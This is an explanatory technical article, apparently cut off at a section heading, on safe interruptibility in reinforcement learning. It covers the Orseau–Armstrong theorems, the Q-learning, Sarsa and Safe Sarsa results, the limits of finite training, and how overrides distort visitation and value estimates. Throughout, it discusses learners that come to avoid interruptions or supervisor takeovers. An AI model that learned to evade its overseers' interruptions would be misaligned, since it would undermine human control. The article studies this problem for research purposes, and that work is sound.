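# How interruptions distort a reinforcement learner's behaviour during finite training

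## What do the safe interruptibility theorems guarantee, and what do they leave open?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Often a supervisor oversees the training and occasionally intervenes, for example to stop a robot that is about to roll off a loading dock. An interruption is a temporary override of this kind, in which a fixed policy such as "stop" or "step back" replaces the agent's own policy in choosing actions. The agent continues to learn during the interruption.

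A reinforcement learner that is interrupted during training may learn the wrong thing, such as how to keep its supervisor from stepping in. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong (2016) proved that some common learning algorithms end up with the policy they would have learned without interruptions, and that at least one other does not. However, their theorems concern only the limit of infinite training, and all real training is finite.

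### Q-learning and Sarsa

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return, $\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$. A reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as the same reward now. This discounting keeps the total finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

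A Q-value is an estimate of the discounted reward that follows from taking a given action in a given state. The true values under optimal behaviour, $Q^*$, satisfy

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

An agent that had $Q^*$ could simply pick the action with the highest value in every state. But it starts without $Q^*$ and without the transition probabilities, so it keeps a table of guesses and corrects one entry per step. Q-learning makes the correction like this, with $\alpha_t$ as the learning rate:

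$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha_t\left[r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a')\right].$$

Sarsa, an algorithm of about the same age, uses

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha_t\left[r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right],$$

where $a_{t+1}$ is the action the agent really takes next. The expression in square brackets is the target, the number towards which the old guess moves. Suppose the reward is 0, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the next state offers one action with an estimated value of 10 and another with an estimated value of 0. If the agent takes the bad action, for whatever reason, Sarsa's target is 0 while Q-learning's target is 9. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it learns the value of a policy other than the one executed. Sarsa is on-policy: it learns the value of the behaviour that actually happens, blunders included.

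Both algorithms need exploration, because an agent that always picks the action it currently rates highest may never learn that another action is better. The common method is the $\varepsilon$-greedy policy, in which the agent picks a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks the action with the highest Q-value. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) covers both the algorithms and this policy.

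### The robot in the rain

Orseau and Armstrong open with a robot that can either stay in a warehouse and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1 because that job is more important. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human has to go out, shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the robot gets no reward for that trip. If the learner treats these interruptions as part of the task, going outside is worth only 0.5 on average, which is less than the reward for sorting. The robot therefore learns to stay inside, even though the human intervened only to get it out of the rain, not to make it prefer sorting.

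(The numbers work as a sketch and no further. Going outside takes a step with no reward, so if carrying a box brings the robot back in, a round trip averages 0.5 a step even in perfect weather.)

The designer in this example has specified the reward function correctly, so the distortion comes entirely from the interventions. Deleting the interrupted stretches from the training data may not fix this, because, as Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote, doing so is likely to introduce a bias as well. Armstrong had earlier suggested giving the agent a compensatory reward after each interruption. The 2016 paper instead leaves the observations and rewards alone and changes the agent's behaviour, so that the data look as though the agent had decided to follow a different policy for a while. If an override makes the robot walk in from the rain, the environment responds just as it would if the robot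 had chosen to walk in.

### The interruption scheme

Three ingredients make up the scheme. The initiation function $I$ gives, for each situation, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the situation calls for an interruption. A detector that recognises a cliff edge could supply it, or a signal from an operator's remote control. The interruption policy $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$ is whatever the agent must do while the override lasts. The third ingredient is the interruption probability $\theta_t$, which scales $I$ down. In an MDP, where everything may depend on the current state alone, the policy that the agent executes is the mixture

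$$\mathrm{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1-\theta_t I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

The mixture is called the interruptible policy, and $\pi$, the part that learns, is its base policy. For example, if the robot is in a state where $I = 1$ and $\theta_t = 0.9$, the interruption policy always stops, and the base policy always drives forward, then the robot stops with probability 0.9 and drives forward with probability 0.1.

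Orseau and Armstrong explain in a remark that $\theta$ and $I$ give the probability that the agent follows the interruption policy *once the button is down*. Both are therefore part of the agent, while how often people press the button is part of the environment. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) uses the same interpretation. The agent observes whether the button is pushed ($I = 1$) or released ($I = 0$), and $\theta_t$ is the probability that it complies when the button is pushed. A low $\theta$ therefore means that pressing the button often fails to interrupt the agent, regardless of how often people press it.

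A button that always works can stop the agent from ever learning. If the robot halts every time it comes near the dock, it never tries any other action there, and its estimates for those actions stay at their initial values. The probability that an interruption takes effect, $\theta_t$, therefore has to start below 1. It also has to rise to 1 in the limit, because the goal is an agent that obeys. How slowly it must rise matters a good deal for finite training, and the paper's own schedules are slow.

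### What "safe" means

Let $h_{<t}$ be the history up to step $t$ that the agent produced under interruptions. Write $V^{\pi}(h_{<t})$ for the discounted reward to expect from that point on if the agent follows the base policy and no interruption ever comes again, and $V^{*}(h_{<t})$ for the same quantity under the policy that is optimal without interruptions. The gap

$$\Delta_t = V^{*}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}(h_{<t})$$

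is the amount by which the base policy falls short at step $t$. Orseau and Armstrong define two grades of safety from it. A base policy is strongly asymptotically safely interruptible if, for any $I$ and any interruption policy, there is some sequence $\theta_t \to 1$ under which

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \Delta_t = 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

The weak grade only requires the running average of the gap to vanish:

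$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} \Delta_k = 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

A policy whose gap is 1 at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and 0 at all other steps, passes the weak test but fails the strong one. By step one million its gaps add up to 7, an average of 0.000007, but the gap keeps returning to 1. The weak test is meant for agents that have to keep exploring forever. Orseau and Armstrong prove that an idealised, uncomputable agent that can learn in any deterministic computable environment passes it.

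The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Armstrong was a research associate, stated the aim more plainly when it announced the paper. The agent should act as though it will never be interrupted again, no matter how many times it has been interrupted before.

The optimal policy for the uninterrupted task trivially passes the strong test. The base policy that collects the most reward *given* that interruptions will continue fails even the weak test, as Orseau and Armstrong show with a two-state example. It fails because avoiding places where interruptions happen can increase its reward. The robot that stays inside out of the rain is doing well by that standard. Safe interruptibility therefore requires a learner to forgo reward it could have had, even though maximising that reward might seem to be its purpose. Anyone who scores an interrupted agent by the reward it collects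 needs to take this into account.

### The three results

All three results assume bounded rewards and a finite "communicating" MDP, in which the agent can get from any state to any other in finite time. They also assume that, for each state-action pair, the learning rates have an infinite sum and their squares have a finite sum. A rate of $1/n$ on the $n$-th visit to a pair meets both conditions. The infinite sum lets the learner's estimates move as far as needed from their initial values, and the finite sum of squares lets the noise in individual samples average out.

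The two positive results need one more condition, which Orseau and Armstrong adapt from *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000). The base policy must become greedy in the limit, so that random exploration dies away, and the *executed* policy must still visit every state-action pair infinitely often. Interruptions make the second requirement harder to meet, because a $\theta_t$ close to 1 leaves the agent few free choices in the states where the button is down.

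Q-learning is strongly safe under these conditions with $\theta_t \to 1$. Its target uses the table's value for the best next action, even when an override forces a different one. If the learner visits every state-action pair infinitely often, the table therefore converges to $Q^*$, and a base policy that is greedy in the limit becomes optimal.

Sarsa is not safe, even weakly. Its target contains the action that really comes next, so during an interruption it learns what being interrupted is worth, and the table settles on the fixed point

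$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Bigl[\theta I(s')\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}} Q(s',a') + \bigl(1-\theta I(s')\bigr)\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Bigr].$$

As $\theta$ rises to 1 the interruption policy's share of this value grows instead of fading, so the bias is persistent: more training does not remove it. (The theorem is a "not in general". Where the interruptions leave the ranking of actions unchanged, Sarsa still ends up with the right policy, by luck.)

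Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa with a variant called Safe Sarsa, which is strongly safe under the same conditions as Q-learning. It replaces $a_{t+1}$ in the update target with an action $a'$ that the agent draws from its base policy and need not carry out. The target then no longer depends on the interruption policy, and as exploration goes to zero the values converge to $Q^*$, as ordinary Sarsa's would without interruptions.

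*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) proves the positive results again in a wider model, where the executed action may depend in any way on the current state and the agent's whole policy. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa, which the paper calls Virtual Sarsa, still converge to the $Q^*$ of the unmodified task if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. In this model, the equations that ordinary Sarsa is meant to solve may have no solution, which is worse than a biased one.

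Langlois and Everitt also dispute a popular summary of the 2016 results. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike and colleagues (2017) wrote that off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning are safely interruptible because they are unaffected by which policy generates the data, whereas on-policy algorithms are not, though a simple modification sometimes helps. Langlois and Everitt reply that the on-policy/off-policy distinction does not predict safe interruptibility, since they count Virtual Sarsa as on-policy and it behaves like Q-learning. The disagreement is partly about terminology, because Safe Sarsa is on-policy with respect to the base policy and off-policy with respect to the executed one. The next action used in the update target determines whether an algorithm is safely interruptible.

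Their analysis also bears on whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly without using a Q-table, can easily be made safe, a question Orseau and Armstrong left open. A method that searches for the policy with the highest observed reward will, if it succeeds, find the best policy for the environment with its interruptions included. This is the reward-collecting policy from the two-state example, which fails the weak test. Black-box search of this sort therefore looks like a poor candidate, at least without modification.

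### Why nothing follows for a finite run

Orseau and Armstrong (2016) do not know whether $\theta_t$ could rise to 1 faster without preventing convergence. They also note that their scheme does not suit scheduled interruptions, such as an hour every night at 2am, where the agent should ideally put its work in order beforehand. Yudkowsky (2017) points out in *Interruptibility* that the approach addresses what an agent learns from past interruptions, and does not cover an agent intelligent enough to foresee being switched off before it has ever happened.

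The gap that matters for ordinary training runs is a humbler one. Orseau and Armstrong gloss their definition by saying that interruptions may bias the agent's decisions but that "this bias vanishes with time". They give no rate. Convergence with probability 1 means that for any tolerance you care to name, each run has some step after which $\Delta_t$ stays below it. The theorem puts no bound on that step, which may also differ from one run to the next. Richard Möhn, in a notebook now titled *Outdated*, noticed this early on: agents that meet the definition can still be influenced by interruptions, as they only have to converge in the end. (He has since withdrawn the notebook's experimental conclusions, but this remark doesn't depend on them.)

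How much freedom does the missing rate leave? In a finite communicating MDP, all of it. Take a Q-learner that satisfies the assumptions and replace its first $N$ steps with anything you like. The operator can hold the button down the whole time, or the robot can drive in circles. At the end of it the Q-table may contain any finite numbers whatever. From step $N+1$ onwards, run the algorithm as before. Now go through the conditions:

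- Every state-action pair still gets infinitely many visits, since taking a finite number away from infinity leaves infinity, and in a communicating MDP the agent can get everywhere from wherever the first $N$ steps left it.
- The learning rates still add up to infinity, because each is at most 1 and only $N$ steps have changed, and for the same reason their squares still have a finite sum.
- The limits of $\theta_t$ and $\varepsilon_t$ do not depend on their first $N$ terms.
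- The state of the Q-table at step $N$ is just a new starting point, and the starting point is free. Langlois and Everitt's version of the algorithm begins with the instruction to fill in the table arbitrarily.

So the theorem still applies to the doctored learner, for any finite $N$. The definition of safety doesn't constrain the first $N$ steps either. A limit of $\Delta_t$ doesn't depend on any finite number of initial steps. The weak grade uses an average that includes those steps, but with rewards between 0 and 1 no single gap exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$. The first $N$ steps therefore contribute at most $N/\bigl((1-\gamma)\,t\bigr)$, which goes to zero as $t$ grows. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a million ruined steps, that bound takes a billion steps to fall to 0.01.

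The argument depends on the environment being communicating. If the robot can roll off the dock and never get back, a bad start can put the warehouse permanently out of reach, and infinite exploration fails. The theorem then doesn't apply, so it provides no guarantee about the robot's behaviour.

The theorem does not rule out an interrupted Q-learner behaving badly for a trillion steps, but a particular algorithm with particular schedules in a particular MDP may do well much sooner. Showing this would require a bound on the error after a stated number of steps. The lack of such a bound comes from the type of convergence theorem used, not from interruptions. Kearns and Singh (1998) note that the classical convergence results for Q-learning assume experience from an arbitrary exploration policy and prove convergence to the optimum from there. Orseau and Armstrong apply a theorem of this type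 to the interruptible policy, so their result also guarantees nothing about behaviour after a finite number of steps.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* points out that anyone who can train an agent without interruptions may as well do so and switch them on afterwards, since the optimal policy is safe anyway. The paper says the real difficulty is with an agent that keeps learning in a changing environment and must be interrupted while it learns. But the proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume one fixed MDP, so they don't cover this case. If the task changes every few months, the agent is always within the first $N$ steps of the current task.

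### Four things to ask after $T$ steps

If training stops at step $T$, the question "Did the interruptions distort the result?" could have at least four meanings, and their answers can differ.

The distance between a Q-table's entries and $Q^*$ does not by itself determine whether the learner chooses the right action. If carrying boxes is truly worth 10 and sorting 8, a table that lists them as 3 and 2 is badly wrong but still leads to the right choice. If the true values are 9.0 and 8.9, an error of 0.1 in each entry is enough to swap them, though choosing the wrong option loses little value when the two are so close.

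The definition of safe interruptibility concerns the base policy, through $\Delta_t$. This is also the policy the agent follows when deployed without the override. At a finite $T$, it may rank some actions wrongly, and it usually still includes some random exploration.

The executed policy, which combines the base policy with the override, does not approach the optimal policy even in the limit. (Langlois and Everitt call the base policy "virtual" and the executed policy "empirical".) As $\theta_t$ goes to 1, the executed policy approaches the interruption policy wherever $I = 1$, as intended for a stop button. In a short run, it can also make the learner look safer than it is. A robot that the override halts at the dock nearly every time will have a nearly clean record there, though its base policy may not have learned to avoid the edge.

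The reward collected up to step $T$ is a separate quantity, and the theorems guarantee nothing about it for any $T$. $\Delta_t$ counts only reward from step $t$ onward, so it leaves out any reward already lost to interruptions. A safely interruptible learner can keep earning less than one that has learned to avoid interruptions.

There is an exact finite-time result, but it concerns a single update. El Mhamdi and colleagues study several agents learning at once, where optimality is too strong a requirement, so they replace the limit with a condition on each step. Given the current state, the action and the Q-values, the distribution of the next Q-values must not depend on $\theta$. Q-learning and the Safe Sarsa update meet this condition from the first step, but ordinary Sarsa does not, because the next action in its sample depends on $\theta$. However, the condition takes the state and action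 as given, and El Mhamdi and colleagues add that interruptions can make the learner update some state-action pairs more often than others, especially when they push it towards particular states. An interrupted Q-learner and an uninterrupted one would therefore learn the same thing from the same experience, but their experiences over $T$ steps differ.

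## How do interruptions change which states a learner visits?

The usual measure of where a policy takes an agent is its discounted state visitation,

$$d_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

Under a policy $\pi$, each state $s$ gets a share $d_\pi(s)$ of the agent's time, with early steps counting for more than late ones. The shares add up to 1. If a run had a chance of $1-\gamma$ of ending after every step, $d_\pi(s)$ would be the probability that it ended in state $s$. The sum of the absolute differences between two policies' shares, $\|d_{\pi'}-d_\pi\|_1$, measures how differently they divide their time. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 2 if the policies visit no state in common.

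### How far an override can move the visits

An interruption changes an action, the changed action leads to a different state, and the agent carries on from there. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, put a limit on the total effect of such changes. For any two policies,

$$\|d_{\pi'}-d_\pi\|_1 \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\bigl\|\pi'(\cdot\mid s)-\pi(\cdot\mid s)\bigr\|_1 .$$

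The bound follows from an exact identity. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another under $\pi$. Then

$$d_{\pi'}-d_\pi \;=\; \gamma\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n P_{\pi'}^{\,n}\,\bigl(P_{\pi'}-P_\pi\bigr)\,d_\pi .$$

From right to left, the terms in the expression represent the ordinary visits of $\pi$, a single action chosen by $\pi'$ instead, and the diverted agent's next $n$ steps. The discounts $\gamma^n$ sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and one step can divert no more probability than the difference between the two policies' action choices.

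Now let $\pi'$ be the interruptible policy, with $\theta$ held fixed. Subtracting the base policy from Orseau and Armstrong's mixture leaves $\theta I(s)\,(\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}-\pi)$. Two probability distributions differ by at most 2 in this measure, so

$$\bigl\|d_{\mathrm{INT}_\theta(\pi)}-d_\pi\bigr\|_1 \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma\theta}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\bigl[I(s)\bigr].$$

The expectation is the share of time the agent would spend in states where the button is down if nobody interrupted it. If that share is 1%, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\theta=0.5$, interruptions can shift the distribution of state visits by at most 0.09.

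The bound is sometimes exact. Suppose a robot starts at a fork between two rooms, neither of which it can leave once inside. Its base policy takes it left, and the override sends it right. The true shift and the bound are both $2\gamma\theta$, because a single override determines where the robot spends the rest of the run.

The bound is usually loose. If the robot is up against a wall, "stop" and "drive forward" lead to the same next state, so the override has no effect there, but the bound still counts it in full. The bound also counts diversions that cancel out, such as when overrides shift as many visits from the left aisle to the right as from the right to the left. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ corresponds to a robot that never gets back on course after a diverted step, although a robot that stops for one second and then drives on is soon where it would have been anyway. The bound is uninformative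 once it passes 2, which happens when $\theta\,\mathbb{E}[I]$ reaches about 11% for $\gamma=0.9$ and about 1% for $\gamma=0.99$.

### A corridor

A robot might have to cross a corridor of $k$ cells to reach a far room. The button is down in every cell, and the interruption policy is "return", which sends the robot straight back to its starting point. If the base policy always moves forward, the robot gets through with probability $(1-\theta)^k$ per attempt. With three cells, it succeeds on average once in eight attempts when $\theta=0.5$ and once in a thousand when $\theta=0.9$.

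The table gives the exact visitation shares for $\gamma=0.9$, assuming that the robot stays in the far room once it gets there.

| $\theta$ | Chance of crossing | Start | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Far room | True shift | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.081 | 0.073 | 0.656 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.112 | 0.091 | 0.074 | 0.598 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.302 | 0.272 | 0.122 | 0.055 | 0.248 | 0.85 | 2.20 |
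| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.501 | 0.451 | 0.041 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 1.52 | 3.95 |

Interruptions sharply reduce visits to the far room and increase visits to the start and the first cell. The second cell gets extra visits at $\theta=0.5$ but loses half its share at $\theta=0.9$, so being near the entrance does less to keep a cell visited as the override becomes more reliable. The bound is already useless in the third row, where the true shift is well under half of the maximum.

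In the theorems, $\theta$ changes during training. One schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove slow enough for convergence allows $\theta = 1-1/\sqrt{n}$ at the $n$-th visit to a state. The robot then passes a cell with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$-th visit, so $N$ visits produce roughly $2\sqrt{N}$ passages. A million visits to the first cell therefore produce about 2,000 to the second, fewer than 100 to the third, and fewer than 20 arrivals in the far room. The convergence proof requires only that the number of arrivals grow without limit, which it does. El Mhamdi and colleagues, who use similar schedules, remark that $\theta$ may rise faster in practice because operators won't try to interrupt at every step. In this corridor they do try at every step, so a faster rise would make crossings even rarer.

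### The feedback loop

So far the base policy has been fixed. But a learner's base policy depends on its Q-values, which depend on the states it has visited. A change in which states it visits can therefore change its policy, which can change its visits further.

Suppose the robot earns a small reward for sorting boxes at the start and a large one in the far room. It learns by Q-learning from a table of zeros and hasn't yet reached the room. Every interruption in the corridor supplies a sample of the action "return". The Q-value of "return" rises because the action leads directly back to the start, where the robot can earn the sorting reward. The Q-value of "forward" rises by less, because the robot would still have to come back from the next cell. Soon "return" is the greedy action in all three cells and sorting is the greedy action at the start. The base policy then avoids the corridor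 even without an override.

With two actions per state and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the robot now chooses "forward" with probability 0.05. It needs four such choices in a row to reach the room, which happens about once in 160,000 tries even if all interruptions stop. With $\theta=0.5$ it happens about once in 1.3 million tries, and with $\theta=0.9$ about once in 160 million. If "forward" were the greedy action everywhere, an uninterrupted robot would reach the room about four times out of five.

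An uninterrupted learner can fall into this trap too, since it also has to find the room by chance. Interruptions make the trap more likely by preventing crossings and by filling the table with samples of "return". The bound above does not account for this loop because it compares one base policy with and without its override, whereas here most of the change comes from the base policy itself.

The loop can also help, depending on where the interruption policy takes the robot. If the policy took the robot into the far room instead of back to the start, the learner would receive the large reward early, and its own choices would soon lead it there.

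### Takeovers by teachers and people

Robotics researchers often let a supervisor take over in order to teach, which gives the same mathematics a different purpose. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, study a fixed teacher policy $\pi_t$ that takes control from a learning student $\pi_s$ whenever a switch $\mathcal{T}(s)$ equals 1. For the resulting mixed policy $\pi_b$ they prove

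$$\|d_{\pi_b}-d_{\pi_s}\|_1 \;\le\; \frac{\beta\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_b}}\bigl\|\pi_t(\cdot\mid s)-\pi_s(\cdot\mid s)\bigr\|_1 ,$$

where $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is the rate of takeovers, weighted by how much teacher and student disagree. The proof applies the same lemma, with $\mathcal{T}(s)$ in the place of $\theta I(s)$ and the teacher in the place of the interruption policy. One difference is useful in practice: the average runs over the states that the mixed policy visits, so an engineer can estimate the right-hand side from the training log, without ever letting the student run unsupervised. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, a paper on autonomous driving, reuses the result for human-guided control; *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) adds nothing to the bound itself.

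Xue and colleagues warn that a large gap between the two visitations can "ruin the training" of the student, and they shrink it by reducing $\beta$. Their algorithm, TS2C, adds a penalty to the step just before each takeover. In their driving simulator, the takeover rate drops quickly once the student starts to drive, and training converges within 200,000 steps whether the teacher is good or poor. This serves their purpose, but the penalty trains the student to avoid places where the teacher steps in. Safe interruptibility rules that out, so a designer who wants the learner to be indifferent to interruptions can't shrink the gap this way.

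Learning only to avoid interruptions can also leave much of the learner's behaviour undetermined. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) considers a learner that never sees the task reward and is penalised only when a supervisor presses an emergency stop. The rate of stops is a linear function of how often the learner visits each state-action pair, so the visitation patterns with the fewest stops form a flat face of the set of all possible patterns. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, the face shrinks to a single point, which corresponds to the optimal policy. If the supervisor stops only one bad action in one bad state, the face is large and contains many useless policies. In the paper's simulated lander example, the supervisor intervenes when the lander descends too fast near the ground, and a learner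 that only avoids interventions stays off the ground altogether. In the corridor, a robot trained this way would have no reason to leave its starting point.

The formula for the interruptible policy in an MDP also assumes that the button depends on the current state, but people don't seem to interrupt that way. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded 8 participants supervising a simulated robot arm on 3 tasks. The ratio of the value of the robot's action to that of the best available action was nearly the same whether or not the participant took over. Progress over the preceding steps did differ, with people taking over when the robot had stalled or was losing ground. So $I$ depends on recent history. Orseau and Armstrong's general definition allows this dependence, and they note that the environment remains Markovian because the dependence affects only the policy.

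The bound also still holds. For any policy with memory, there is a memoryless one with the same discounted visitation, so $\theta\,\mathbb{E}[I]$ can be replaced by the discounted share of steps under override in the interrupted run. In the data from the 8 participants, human corrections made up roughly 40,000 of 200,000 transitions. Taking that fifth as the share, with $\gamma=0.99$, gives a bound of about 40, but the largest possible shift is 2. The bound is therefore no help for takeovers this frequent, and the shift has to be measured.

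Takeovers after a stall probably have a different effect from the interruptions in the corridor. The robot has already collected data on being stuck, and the person then moves it somewhere it was failing to reach. Teegavarapu and colleagues build on this by giving the learner a bonus for human-corrected steps, and report success rates 10 to 50% higher than those of competing methods. They compared learning methods, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of the altered visits. *UniIntervene++* (2026), which reviews other robot systems of this kind, also lists where the data come from among the things that interventions affect.

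Some safety devices blend the learner's action with a safe one instead of replacing it, which narrows the data in another way. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) analyses a device that executes a weighted average of the two. If the learner's actions follow a bell curve and the safe action has weight $\lambda$, the mean executed action moves towards the safe one and the variance is multiplied by $(1-\lambda)^2$. At $\lambda=0.9$, only 1% of the variance is left. An interruption with $\theta=0.9$ still executes the learner's action unchanged one time in ten, while the blend never does.

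An override can also change which states the learner visits after it ends. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) flew simulated drones in matched pairs, with the same starting conditions and random seed, and interrupted one of each pair. The trained policy had a memory, which kept updating during the override on observations from a flight path the policy hadn't chosen. After the policy regained control, the interrupted drone collided more often. The researchers attribute this to a loop in which the altered memory changes the drone's actions, which change its path and so its next observations. Giving the policy separate information about interruptions cut these collisions by up to 74%. The overrides in these tests came after training, so the loop can occur without any change in the learner's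 values.

### Tables and shared networks

When a tabular learner converges, visiting some states a thousand times as often as others affects only the speed of convergence. Updating one entry leaves the others unchanged, and the infinitely many visits that convergence requires can come in any proportions. The entries for the far room converge much more slowly than those for the first cell, but both converge to $Q^*$.

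When several learners train together, El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that uneven updates can push the Q-values towards one of several equilibria. For example, two cars that meet on a narrow road can avoid a collision by both swerving left or both swerving right. If one driver's override always steers right, the pair will probably settle on right. Interruptions can therefore determine which equilibrium the cars reach, and further training may not undo that. They can't create a new equilibrium, though, because under the conditions El Mhamdi and colleagues set, the fixed points of the learning rule don't depend on $\theta$.

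A neural network raises a harder problem, because all states share its weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error over the data, and an average counts each state in proportion to its visits. Roughly, the network minimises

$$\sum_s d(s)\,\bigl(\hat V_w(s)-V(s)\bigr)^2 ,$$

where $\hat V_w(s)$ is its estimate for state $s$ with weights $w$. Take the crudest possible case, a "network" with a single weight that serves as the estimate for every state in the corridor example. Suppose the true value is 10 in the far room and 2 everywhere else. The best single number is the visit-weighted average, which is 7.2 without interruptions, 4.0 at $\theta=0.5$ and 2.0 at $\theta=0.9$. More data from the same distribution only makes the learner surer of the same wrong number.

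Real networks have many weights, and one that could fit every state exactly would have the same best fit however often each state was visited. When a network can't fit every state, improving its accuracy in one region reduces it in another, and the proportion of visits to each region determines the balance. Even a network that could fit every state needs enough data. Xue and colleagues note that with limited training data a Q-network may fail on states it hasn't seen. Their remedy is to train several networks and let the teacher take over when their estimates disagree, which is a sign that the state is unfamiliar. This protects the vehicle, but it also gives the student the least practice in the states the networks have learned least about.

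Letting $\theta$ rise to 1 can make matters worse for a shared network. On the $1-1/\sqrt{n}$ schedule, the learner reaches the far room infinitely often, but the room's share of all visits falls to zero. Infinitely many visits are enough for a table to correct its estimates there. However, a network trained on recent data weights states by their share of visits. If it has to compromise between the corridor and the room, the room's influence on the fit vanishes as training goes on, and a bias that would be temporary in a table persists.

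## How do interruptions bias value estimates before they converge?

Uneven visits delay the convergence of a single learner's Q-table but do not prevent it. Until the table converges, its values can be badly wrong, and interruptions affect which values are wrong and for how long, even though the interruption probability $\theta$ does not appear in Q-learning's update.

### Why a neutral update still leaves a distorted table

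Q-learning is what El Mhamdi and colleagues call a neutral learning rule, and a single learner with such a rule meets their one-step condition:

$$P(Q_{t+1}\mid Q_t,s_t,a_t,\theta)=P(Q_{t+1}\mid Q_t,s_t,a_t).$$

In a real run, however, nobody hands the learner its actions. They come from the interruptible policy. Write $\pi_{Q_t}$ for the base policy that goes with the table $Q_t$. From a given start, the probability of one particular sequence of states, actions and tables over $T$ steps is

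$$\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathrm{INT}_\theta(\pi_{Q_t})(a_t\mid s_t)\;P(s_{t+1},Q_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,Q_t).$$

The right-hand factor doesn't depend on $\theta$, which is the one-step guarantee, but the left-hand factor does. Adding up the probabilities of all the sequences that end in a given table gives the probability of that table after $T$ steps, and this generally depends on $\theta$ as well.

Interruptions can change which value estimates get updated, even in a single step. Suppose an untrained robot picks "drive" or "stop" with equal probability, and the button is down, so an override stops the robot with probability $\theta$. With $\theta=0$, each action's entry has a 50% chance of being updated. With $\theta=0.9$, the entry for "stop" has a 95% chance.

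With several learners, even the single update can depend on $\theta$. El Mhamdi and colleagues give an example in which two learners each earn a reward of 1 if both choose the same one of two actions, and each sees only its own choice. The override makes learner A play 0 and learner B play 1, and B's base policy currently prefers 1 too. When A plays 0, it earns the reward only if B is not interrupted and picks 0 while exploring, which has probability $(1-\theta)\,\varepsilon/2$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 5% without interruptions and 0.5% with $\theta=0.9$. B's interruptions thus lower A's estimate of action 0, even though both learners would earn the reward if they played it. The rest of this section concerns a single learner, for which the one-step guarantee holds.

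### Entries that stay near their starting value

The simplest error comes from a lack of data. Each update with learning rate $\alpha$ multiplies the weight of the old estimate by $1-\alpha$, so after $n$ updates the initial value $Q_0$ still has weight $(1-\alpha)^n$. Suppose an action is truly worth 10, every target equals 10, $Q_0=0$ and $\alpha=0.1$. After 100 samples, the estimate is almost exactly 10. If an override with $\theta=0.9$ replaces the action nine times out of ten, the learner gets only about 10 samples from 100 attempts, and its estimate is about 6.5.

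A learning rate of $1/n$ on the $n$-th visit works better, because the first sample then replaces the initial value. But an entry with no samples keeps the arbitrary value the designer gave it, whatever the learning rate, and the learner uses that value as its estimate.

An estimate that starts at zero is too low for an action with a positive value and too high for one with a negative value. Underestimation can make the agent avoid states in which it is interrupted, and overestimation can draw it towards them, as the calculations below show.

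### The maximum of noisy estimates

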